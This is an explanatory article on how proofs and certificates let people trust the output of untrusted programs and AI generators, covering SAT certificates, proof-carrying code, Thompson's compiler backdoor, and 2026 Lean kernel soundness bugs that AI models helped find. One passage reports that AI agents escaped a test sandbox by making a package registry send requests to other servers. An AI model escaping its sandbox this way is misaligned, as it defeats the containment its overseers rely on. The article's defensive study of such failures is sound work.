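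The same limit applies to safety. If a program Q breaks some rule, such as "never delete the log", then for any program M one can build a new program that simulates M and then runs Q if the simulation ends. The new program breaks the rule if and only if M stops. A program that could decide safety for all programs could therefore decide which programs stop, and Turing showed that no program can do that. Kang and Kim note that this construction works only if some program breaks the rule and the simulation neither breaks it nor prevents Q from breaking it afterwards.

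Henry Rice generalized the argument in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, then no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Kang and Kim avoid relying on Rice's theorem because whether a program escapes from a sandbox depends on more than its inputs and outputs. For example, two programs can give the same outputs for the same inputs even if only one of them deletes a log.

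Both theorems are about a single procedure that gives the right answer for *every* program. They do not rule out a proof that a particular program is safe, and engineers can deliberately write programs for which such a proof is easy. Kang and Kim recommend this approach for any system that contains an AI agent, so that the system has a safety proof before anyone deploys it.

Every consistent theory lacks safety proofs for some safe programs. If a theory could prove every safe program safe, then searching in parallel for a violation and a safety proof would always find one or the other. That would decide safety for every program, which no algorithm can do.

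Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and someone could in principle check every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so in practice the defender of a real system also needs a proof that doesn't check the states one by one.

### How a finite proof covers infinitely many runs

The following program manages a buffer, a block of memory with eight slots for storing items.

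```
used := 0
free := 8
repeat forever:
    read a command
    if it is "put" and free > 0:
        used := used + 1
        free := free - 1
    if it is "take" and used > 0:
        used := used - 1
        free := free + 1
```

The safety claim is that `used` never exceeds 8. A ninth item would overwrite memory outside the buffer. The program never stops, and the first 100 puts and takes alone have 2^100 possible sequences, so nobody can test them all.

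The usual method of proof is to find an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. The obvious candidate, `used` ≤ 8, fails because it allows the state in which `used` is 8 and `free` is 1, and a "put" would then raise `used` to 9. The program never reaches this state, but the proof must check each step from every state the candidate allows, including unreachable ones.

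A stronger property does work: `used` + `free` = 8, and `free` is not negative.

1. At the start, 0 + 8 = 8, and `free` is 8.
2. A "put" adds 1 to `used` and subtracts 1 from `free`, so the sum stays the same. It happens only if `free` is at least 1, so `free` does not become negative. A "take" also leaves the sum the same, and it increases `free`. Any other command changes nothing.
3. Since `used` = 8 − `free` and `free` is not negative, `used` is at most 8.

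The property holds at every point of every run, by induction on the number of steps. This buffer has only nine reachable states, so a program could also check the property by listing them. But if we replace 8 with N throughout, the same three arguments prove the claim for every buffer size, while a program could not list the states for every size.

The checker only has to confirm these three parts. For large programs, finding the invariant is usually the hard part. Kang and Kim's proposition applies to this search as it does to any other, so a failure to find an invariant doesn't mean the program is unsafe.

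### Four conditions for relying on a safety proof

Suppose a checker has accepted a safety proof for a system in use. Kang and Kim give four conditions that the proof does not establish but that must hold before anyone can conclude the system is safe. The checker must be sound, the theory must be consistent, the definitions must express what people mean by "safe", and the system model must match the real system.

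The checker's soundness is itself a Π1 claim about a program, so passing tests cannot prove it. Kernels do have bugs, such as the one Lean (2026) fixed in July 2026.

The second condition is that the theory has no contradictions. This is enough to guarantee that any Π1 claim it proves is true. Suppose a theory proved that a buffer never overflows, but some sequence of 20 commands did overflow it. That run is a finite calculation, so the theory could also prove, step by step, that the buffer overflows, which would contradict the first proof.

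Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. Numbers can encode proofs, so T can express claims about its own proofs, and Gödel constructed a statement G that is true exactly if T has no proof of G. If T proved G, it could check that proof by calculation and prove that G has a proof, which means that G is false. T would then prove both G and its negation, making it inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

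This argument is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. A stronger theory can prove the first one consistent, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. If Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can prove within it that a kernel which accepts every correct proof will never accept a proof of False. But one can prove there that a kernel follows Lean's rules.

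People rely instead on long experience and on comparisons between theories. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 result that type theory, the kind of logic Lean uses, and set theory can largely be translated into each other. Translating one version of type theory into set theory requires the usual axioms of set theory plus extra axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in that version would therefore also produce one in set theory with those axioms. Kang and Kim add that all proofs in a theory share the same assumption of consistency, which logicians have studied for a century, while each new program needs its own safety claim.

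The definitions pose a different problem. The buffer proof has the same kind of gap as the zlib theorem, since a program that ignored every command would also satisfy the claim. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) build on a point James Fetzer made in 1988 to argue that another program could not check whether a formal statement means what people intended. A program can compare the statement only with another formal statement, which somebody would have to write and which would raise the same question. These comparisons end when a person judges that some formal statement has the intended meaning.

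Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove a related result in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. A faithful translation into Lean requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and they show that this is harder than deciding which programs stop. Like Turing's theorem, the result limits general methods, but a mathematician can still check a particular translation.

The last condition, on the system model, applies only to claims about real systems. In the July breach, the agents escaped through a package registry, a service for downloading software. According to Kang and Kim, the tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A proof that nothing could escape the sandbox as modelled would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped. Likewise, the buffer can overflow despite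 its proof if another program can change `free`.

### Proof as a social process

Some critics doubt that formal proofs give people good reason for confidence. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof alone does not settle much, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group's work later supported the Americans, but still nobody had located the error.

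Proofs about programs do not go through this process, because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take the result on faith. They added that the message would never appear for real programs, which are never perfect.

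That prediction was wrong. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, points to Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler. Mathematicians have also begun to accept proofs that nobody has read. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude, along with a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

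Fukui thinks De Millo and colleagues were right that accepting a proof is a social process, but wrong about "where the social process would end up". People now examine the statement, its definitions and the checker instead of all 17 million lines. They still need a readable argument to understand why the theorem is true.

Other parts of the 1979 paper have held up better. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that what people want from a program is informal at first, so the step to a formal specification must be informal too. They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which engineers who believe a system cannot fail leave out its safeguards, making any failure worse. Their example was the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. Leslie Lamport, who replied at the time in a *Letter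 to the Editor*, later said the paper made excellent observations but considered only the most naive case for verification.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, revive the argument against Lean and OpenAI's October manuscripts. An unreadable proof, they write, conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and offers no ideas that anyone could use on another problem. That is a serious drawback in mathematics, but someone who relies on the buffer program mainly needs to know that it won't overflow, and one reliable bit is enough for that.

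Benjamin Friedman makes the milder objection, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". This fairly describes readers who take someone else's word that Lean accepted the proof. Readers who run a checker themselves depend on less, but they still have to trust the checker and whatever it runs on.

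### Who checks the checker?

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how hard it can be to justify that trust. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he describes an attack that uses a modified C compiler. A C compiler turns C source code into code a machine can run. The attack has three steps.

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed.
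2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source code. The compiled version kept putting them back.

The source code of both programs now looked harmless, but the login program still accepted the secret password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. A compiler could compromise a proof checker in the same way, by recognising the kernel's source code and leaving out the comparison in the `apply` rule. A mathematician who read all 400 lines of the kernel would find nothing wrong.

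DeMillo and Lipton apply Thompson's argument to Lean. They correctly list the kernel, the C++ compiler that built it and the operating system among the things a reader has to trust, but they are mistaken to include the language model's chain of reasoning and its translation into Lean. The reader doesn't have to trust either of those once a kernel has checked the proof and the reader has checked the formal statement and its definitions.

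*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* makes a stronger case that a single undetected flaw could spread. Once a false theorem gets into a shared library, it can be used to prove anything. One example is a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, that exploited a bug in Lean. The paper says everyone who reviewed this disproof could see that it wasn't legitimate, but people are less likely to notice a flaw buried in millions of lines.

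The main defence is to repeat the check with different tools. David Wheeler worked out how to do this for Thompson's attack, using a method called diverse double-compiling. A second, unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program compiles the same source code again. If the suspect compiler came from that source code, and compiling always gives the same result, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. To escape detection, an attacker would also have to tamper with the second compiler in a compatible way.

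Independent kernels offer similar protection. Lean has an official kernel written in C++ and others written in Rust and in Lean itself. An attack on the C++ compiler would not by itself affect a kernel written in Rust, although compilers for different languages can share components. Running the kernels on different processors guards against faults in the hardware, where Thompson expected hidden changes to be hardest to find.

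Another defence is to prove that the checker is correct. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) includes formal proofs about the method, which a program called prover9 found automatically. A simpler program, Ivy, checked every step, and there is a proof in a third system, ACL2, that Ivy is sound. ACL2 is much larger than Ivy and could have bugs too. But a bug in Ivy could let a wrong proof through only if ACL2 had also accepted a false proof that Ivy is sound, or if the definition of soundness was wrong.

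The regress therefore never ends, but each independent check leaves fewer ways for an error to go undetected. The benefit depends on whether people run these checks. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, plans to let users build a project without the official kernel's checks and then validate everything with a checker of their choice, so that independent checking becomes "the default habit".

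## Certificates built for solvers, algorithms and downloaded code

Many programs answer only one kind of question, so checking their answers doesn't require a logic strong enough for all of mathematics. Programmers have designed certificates for several such programs, and some of the checkers are only a few lines long.

### Programs that justify their answers

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed checking each answer a program gives instead of proving the program correct. Its checkers run the program again on related inputs and look for inconsistencies, so they don't need a certificate.

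One of their checkers deals with graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose a program reports that two graphs, G and H, are not isomorphic. The checker flips a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the labels of that graph, and runs the program on the shuffled graph and G. A correct program reports that these two are isomorphic exactly when the coin picked G. But if G and H are isomorphic, the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin flip, so the program's answer will match the flip only half the time. After 20 rounds, a wrong report has less than one chance in a million of passing.

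This checks a claim of absence without a certificate, but it requires access to the program and leaves nothing for a third party to check later. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) also objects that Blum and Kannan allow complicated checkers and then assume those checkers are correct. The paper recommends certifying algorithms, which return a certificate with every answer. The checker must be simple, and users must be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer.

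Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this view because of a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. From 1991 LEDA included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. The algorithm was correct, but the program implemented it incorrectly. Mehlhorn and Näher changed the program so that when it answers "non-planar", it also outputs a part of the graph that can't be drawn without a crossing.

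A simpler example is two-colouring, the problem of colouring each point of a graph red or blue so that every edge connects different colours. An ordinary program only answers whether this is possible, while a certifying program also supports a "yes" with a colouring and a "no" with an *odd cycle*, a closed route along an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate along the route, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours.

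Take five points with the edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. The program works as follows:

1. It colours A red and its neighbours B and E blue, and records that B and E got their colours from A.
2. It colours C red from B, and D red from E, and records this too.
3. It goes through all the edges and finds that C–D connects two red points.
4. It traces the records back from C to B to A, and from D to E to A. With the edge C–D, these routes form the cycle A–B–C–D–E–A, which has five edges.

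This always gives an odd number. Two points of the same colour are either both an even number of steps from A or both an odd number, so the two routes add up to an even length, and the edge between the points adds one.

The checker confirms that all five edges are in the graph, that each starts where the previous one ended, that the route returns to A, and that the number of edges is odd. If the graph had no edge C–D, the program would instead return a colouring with A, C and D red and B and E blue. The checker would then compare the colours at the two ends of each remaining edge, four in all.

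Users only have to understand why an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. The program can always produce a certificate because every graph without a two-colouring has an odd cycle, but users don't need to know this to rely on a certificate that the checker has accepted.

Some certificates prove the answer only under an assumption. For example, binary search finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it searches. If 40 is not in the list, the certificate can be the two neighbouring entries 37 and 52. These prove that 40 is absent only if the list is sorted, and checking that would mean reading the whole list, which binary search is meant to avoid.

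Even short checkers can contain mistakes. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) discusses a checker for a dating agency that wants to arrange as many dates as possible when each client can have only one. An earlier published version did not test whether any client had two dates, so it could accept a plan with double bookings. Alkassar and colleagues rewrote the checker in C and proved it correct, using an automatic verifier for the code and Isabelle for the mathematics.

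### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A *SAT solver* takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make it true by setting each variable to true or false. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs. They write a formula whose solutions would be inputs that make the chip misbehave, so if the formula has no solution, no input does. The formula is a list of *clauses*, and each clause requires at least one of its parts to be true. Here is a formula with four clauses:

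1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The checker only has to test each clause when the solver finds a solution, but the solver needs to supply a proof if it reports that there is none. PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a results page for solvers of a related kind of problem, gives an example of results without such proofs. The organisers guarantee the "satisfiable" answers because a program has checked each solution, but they warn that "an UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable". They test such an answer only by checking whether another solver has found a solution.

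Formulas with hundreds of variables have too many combinations to try one by one. Solvers instead derive new clauses until they reach a contradiction, and they can list these clauses as a certificate. The most common format is DRAT, which *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) explains in detail. A DRAT proof for the formula above has two lines: the clause "a" and the *empty clause*, which has no parts and so can never be true.

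The checker tests each line by assuming the new clause is false and working out what the other clauses then force.

- **The clause "a".** If a is false, clause 1 forces b to be true and clause 2 forces b to be false. This is a contradiction, so a must be true.
- **The empty clause.** Since a is true, clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces b to be false. This contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption, so the formula has no solution.

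DRAT also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves the checker time. Deleting clauses is safe because it can't remove solutions.

A solver may even add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as adding it can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. Suppose the formula had only clauses 1 and 3. Then "a" would not follow, because making a false and b true satisfies both clauses. But every solution remains a solution if we change a to true, so the solver may add "a". This change can only falsify clauses containing "not a". For each of them, the checker replaces "not a" with the new clause and tests whether the result follows from the formula. Here clause 3 becomes "a or b", which follows because it is clause 1.

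A DRAT checker has to find the clauses that lead to each contradiction, which is slow when there are millions of them. A newer format, LRAT, lists them:

| Number | New clause | Clauses to use, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | 1, 2 |
| 6 | empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

The checker now only has to follow the list. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) credits LRAT with making formally verified checking more efficient. An untrusted program can convert DRAT proofs to LRAT, because a wrong list only makes the checker reject the proof. *PBLean* (2026) lists verified checkers for solver proofs in several proof assistants, including ACL2, Isabelle and Lean. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) turns LRAT certificates into Lean theorems, which people can use in longer proofs.

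### A proof of 200 terabytes

The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize for determining whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled the problem with a SAT solver, proving that such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

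The certificate for 7,824 is the division itself, which a computer can check in a second. For 7,825, the formula has a variable for each number that is true if the number is in the first part. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of them to be in the first part, and the other requires at least one to be outside it.

The solver split the problem into a million cases and finished in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof justifies the simplifications made to the formula, rules out each case, and shows that the cases cover every possibility. One simplification puts the number 2,520 in the first part. The formula doesn't imply this placement, but it is safe because swapping the two parts of any solution gives another solution.

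The proof was almost 200 terabytes long, and still 14 terabytes after compression. Heule and colleagues therefore published a 68-gigabyte file that describes only how to split the problem into cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. Regenerating the proof repeats some of the solver's work but avoids the 21,900 hours the solver spent splitting the problem.

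*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, this time with a formally verified checker. The proof grew to 389 terabytes in the more detailed format this checker needed. Checking took 2,608 processor-days, about five times the 508 needed to solve the cases again, but never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

The verified checker doesn't show that the formula correctly represents the problem about whole numbers. Heule and colleagues generated the formula with a 19-line C program that a reader can check by hand. Other problems need more complicated translations. One example is the empty hexagon theorem, which states that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. *PBLean* notes that Subercaseaux and colleagues used Lean to verify the theorem's translation into a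 SAT problem.

The result for 7,824 partly explains why 7,825 fails. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 has 5,180 and 5,865 in one part, and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 can't go in either part. The explanation is partial because only the computation shows that these four numbers are always divided this way.

### What solver competitions require

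Researchers compare SAT solvers at regular competitions, which have helped make certificates standard. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), the organisers required proofs in some tracks in 2013 and made DRAT the only accepted format in those tracks the next year. In the main track of the 2026 competition, solvers had to certify every answer. The competition disqualifies any solver that produces a wrong answer or certificate, according to its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*.

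SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists separate categories for solvers written by AI, and these solvers must meet the same certification rules as the others. Solvers that use techniques without certificates can enter an experimental track.

The 2024 competition found no wrong certificates, but the checker ran out of time in 44 cases (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). The absence of wrong certificates is good evidence that the solvers answered correctly on the problems whose proofs the organisers could check. It is weaker evidence about solvers in general, because developers know the rules and can test their programs with the same checkers before they enter.

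An accepted proof may also contain assumptions. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) uses a proof format with "trusted additions", clauses that the checker accepts even though they may not follow from the others. The solver adds these clauses to exclude possibilities it has already dealt with. They need a separate justification, like an extra axiom in a proof assistant.

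### Downloaded code that comes with a proof

In 1997 George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, a way to run a program from an untrusted source safely. It works as follows:

1. The receiver sets a safety policy, such as "the program may only read and write within this range of memory".
2. The producer sends the program together with a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The receiver's checker tests the proof against the machine code that arrived.
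4. If the checker accepts the proof, the receiver runs the program.

The receiver doesn't have to trust the producer or the producer's compiler. If someone changes the program in transit, the checker rejects it unless the proof still shows that the changed program is safe.

The trusted base can still be large. In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) report that one of Necula's later systems had about 26,000 lines of trusted code. Of these, 23,000 belonged to a program that read the machine code and worked out which formula the producer had to prove.

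Appel and colleagues wanted to find out how small the trusted base could be. They removed the large program and instead defined in logic how each instruction changes the memory and registers of a Sparc processor. Their definition gives no next step for an illegal instruction or a forbidden memory access. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next step. The whole trusted base came to 2,668 lines:

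| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Proof checker, in C | 803 |
| Axioms and definitions for logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| How the processor encodes instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of "safe" | 105 |

By comparison, the programs that run Java code had 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines. The first web browsers that could run Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the checker's whole trusted base would contain about one such bug.

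About 70 percent of the trusted lines are axioms and definitions, not checker code. Appel and colleagues could run the same proof through a second checker, Twelf, but that wouldn't reveal an error in their description of the processor. They suggest turning the description into a simulator and comparing it with a real machine.

Wu and colleagues report that one of the trusted rules in SpecialJ, a proof-carrying system for Java, was unsound, so even a perfect checker could have accepted an unsafe program. In Appel and colleagues' system, the producer must prove such rules from the basic axioms before using them.

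A checker used for security also has to meet a higher standard than one used for mathematics usually does. A bug in a compiler is unlikely to make a checker accept a wrong proof by accident, but an attacker can study both programs and write a proof that exploits the bug. Appel and colleagues therefore avoided library functions and kept the compiled checker to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read.

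### What certificates cost

In all these cases, people had an exact statement to prove and knew what kind of evidence would prove it. Even with an exact statement, people may not know a fast way to produce the evidence. For example, a graph is *3-connected* if removing any two points leaves it in one piece. Programs could test this in time proportional to the size of the graph, but the best certifying algorithm that McConnell and colleagues knew of in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of points.

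A smaller checker can require a much larger certificate. In Appel and colleagues' first system, a safety proof might be 1,000 times as large as the program. Necula's early proofs were about four times as large as the program. His later ones were about an eighth of its size, not counting some type information that the receiver also needed. In Wu and colleagues' compromise, the producer first sends a set of rules, with proofs that they are sound, and can then use those rules in short certificates for many programs. This added only 366 lines to the trusted base.

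Certificates also take time to produce and check, and the cost varies widely:

| Problem | Cost in time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two-colouring a graph | negligible | McConnell and colleagues |
| Testing whether a graph is planar | certifying takes 2 to 10 times as long | McConnell and colleagues |
| SAT | checking takes about as long as solving, much less with LRAT | Codel and colleagues |
| MaxSAT | checking takes a median of 43 times as long as solving | *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* |

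The SAT figure comes from *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds and checkers 45,000, and counted a problem as unsolved if the checker ran out of time.

MaxSAT solvers look for the best solution when no solution can satisfy every clause, so they have to prove that nothing better exists. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that the checker finished only 485 of 695 proofs, with up to ten hours for each. Writing the proof also made the solver more than 4.6 times slower on a tenth of the problems. The paper concludes that checking is still too slow for practical use.

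SAtRes, a research group that develops solvers that run on hundreds of processors, entered a version of its solver in the 2026 SAT competition that checks each proof while the solver is running. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that this version performed significantly worse than the group's main entry, though it also used a different underlying solver. But according to SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), replacing an unverified checker of this kind with a formally verified one adds less than 20 percent to the running time.

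Faster checkers won't help if the proof itself is too long. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the worst case certificates grow exponentially with the formula, unless the problem classes NP and coNP are the same, and most researchers think they are different. The paper studies *interactive proofs*, in which the checker asks the solver a series of questions instead of reading a certificate, much like the coin-flipping checker for graphs. The checker in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) needs time proportional to the length of the formula, however long the proof is. So far it has handled only small formulas, because the solver's side of the exchange is slow.

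## Searches for errors in proof checkers, and proofs that checkers are correct

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, has a public list of its critical bugs, errors that could have let someone prove False. Its developers have added roughly one entry a year. Each entry gives the affected versions and an estimate of how likely a user was to trigger the bug by accident.

Like Rocq, most proof assistants have had soundness problems, according to *Isabelle's Metalogic* (Nipkow and Roßkopf, 2021). The paper follows John Harrison in separating errors in the logic from errors in the implementation. HOL's early rule for defining constants was an error in the logic, so even a program that implemented it perfectly would have accepted a contradiction. The Lean bugs of 2026 were implementation errors in software whose rules are, as far as anyone knows, consistent.

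A list like Rocq's proves that carefully written kernels contain soundness bugs. It can't show how many remain, because it includes only the bugs people found and reported, and until recently few people were looking. Mathematicians use a proof assistant to prove things they already believe, so they have little reason to write the strange declarations that expose most of these bugs, and the bugs rarely affect them. A generator that will produce anything the checker accepts may be more likely to write such declarations.

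### A search by an AI model in March 2026

In March 2026, Stérin set Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the task of proving False in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean. In about 72 hours it found ten proofs:

| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

The ten successes are easy to confirm, because a proof of False is itself a certificate that the checker has a bug, and anyone can run the checker on it. Finding seven in three days, after decades at about one a year, suggests that the old rate mostly reflected how hard people had looked.

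The zero is much weaker evidence, like any failed search. Stérin also gave the model hints that were more useful for some systems than for others, and a model that knows where earlier bugs were can start looking nearby. The table therefore can't be used to rank the four checkers.

By mid-September, Lean's developers had fixed eight soundness errors in the official kernel or the software it runs on. Some may have entered the code after March, but the first search probably missed most of them.

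### Two bugs in one week of July

The first case depends on a feature of Lean called *metaprogramming*. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and they can build declarations and send them straight to the kernel. Ordinary declarations first go through the *elaborator*, which turns what the user typed into complete terms and rejects many mistakes. A metaprogram can skip those checks, so the kernel has to catch every mistake itself.

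On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean has opaque definitions, whose content later proofs can't look into. The kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for leftover variables that stood for nothing in particular, but it failed to check opaque definitions for them and so accepted incomplete ones. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways.

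Lean's developers recommend a tool called *comparator* for checking proofs from a source that may be dishonest. The user writes the statement in one file, and the generator supplies a proof in another. Comparator exports the finished proof, confirms that it proves the user's statement using only permitted axioms, and has a kernel check it in a separate process from the generator's metaprograms. Lean's benchmark, Lean Eval, states each problem once and counts a solution only if comparator accepts it. The bug of 22 July did not affect comparator, but the next bug did.

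On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing step, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent kernel, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a repair ready within an hour (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

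The error was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a declaration into a simpler auxiliary one before checking it, and the translation dropped certain parts that seemed irrelevant. The kernel therefore never checked those parts, which could contain a term of the wrong type. The elaborator would have caught the term, so the disproof had to bypass it with a metaprogram. But the bad declaration survived export, and comparator's separate process passed it to a kernel with the same error.

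Nanoda, Chris Bailey's checker, did check the place that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of the structure's type in terms that extract one component from a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before anyone reported the official kernel's bug, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and lacked the fix. The disproof combined the two bugs by putting a term that the older nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel did not check.

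Nobody has established why the disproof fit both bugs so well. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

Some people responded by proposing to restrict metaprogramming, so that nobody could write such an attack in Lean. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker could still bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled proof files directly or altering the program's memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad declarations, wherever they come from. De Moura predicts that AI-made exploits are "going to keep happening", as quoted by Openwall (2026), a site that carries security notices.

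### The searches of August and September

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. It found six more programming mistakes, though not all of them threatened soundness. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the release of 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the repairs from July:

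| Kind of change | Number | Effect on comparator |
|---|---|---|
| soundness bug | 5 | two could get past it unless an external checker such as nanoda also ran |
| possible soundness bug | 1 | none |
| mistake with no known effect on soundness | 2 | none stated |
| extra checks as a precaution | 4 | none stated |

One of the five was a name clash. The kernel generates names for its auxiliary declarations, and a user could declare something under a name that the kernel would later use. In another, the kernel did not account for certain types that could turn out to be statements instead of ordinary data.

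The distinction between statements and data matters in Lean because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, one proof of "there is an even number" might use 2 and another might use 4. If users could extract the number from a proof, these equal proofs would have to give the same number, so 2 would equal 4. Lean prevents this by restricting what users can extract from a proof, but a kernel that misclassifies a statement as data doesn't apply the restriction.

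The next release, on 14 September, fixed three more bugs that allowed proofs of False. Selsam reported all three using OpenAI's internal models. Two were in the kernel, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes.

The first involved the test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never calls unequal expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it found and chained them, so that a = b and b = c gave a = c without a new test. The result for a and c then depended on which pairs the kernel had tested before. A specially built input used this to create an induction principle whose type did not match how it computed, and then to derive False. An OpenAI agent later built two different exploits of the same flaw. The repaired kernel stores the result for each pair separately.

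The second error also involved statements and data. If the kernel could not determine whether something was a statement, it treated it as not a statement instead of rejecting the term. It then skipped the restriction on extracting data.

The third route went through Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program, so reading the kernel's logic would not have revealed it. The runtime counts how many parts of a program still use each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory an attacker could push it past its maximum. The runtime would then free an object that the kernel was still using, and the attacker could use the resulting memory corruption to construct a proof of False.

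The same release added precautions against errors nobody had yet found. The kernel now type-checks the induction principles it generates, and limits each number it calculates to 128 megabytes unless a user raises the limit. Lean's trusted base also includes GMP, the library it uses for fast arithmetic on large numbers, and bugs in GMP versions older than 6.3.0 could in rare cases make Lean produce unsound results. Lean now refuses to build with those versions.

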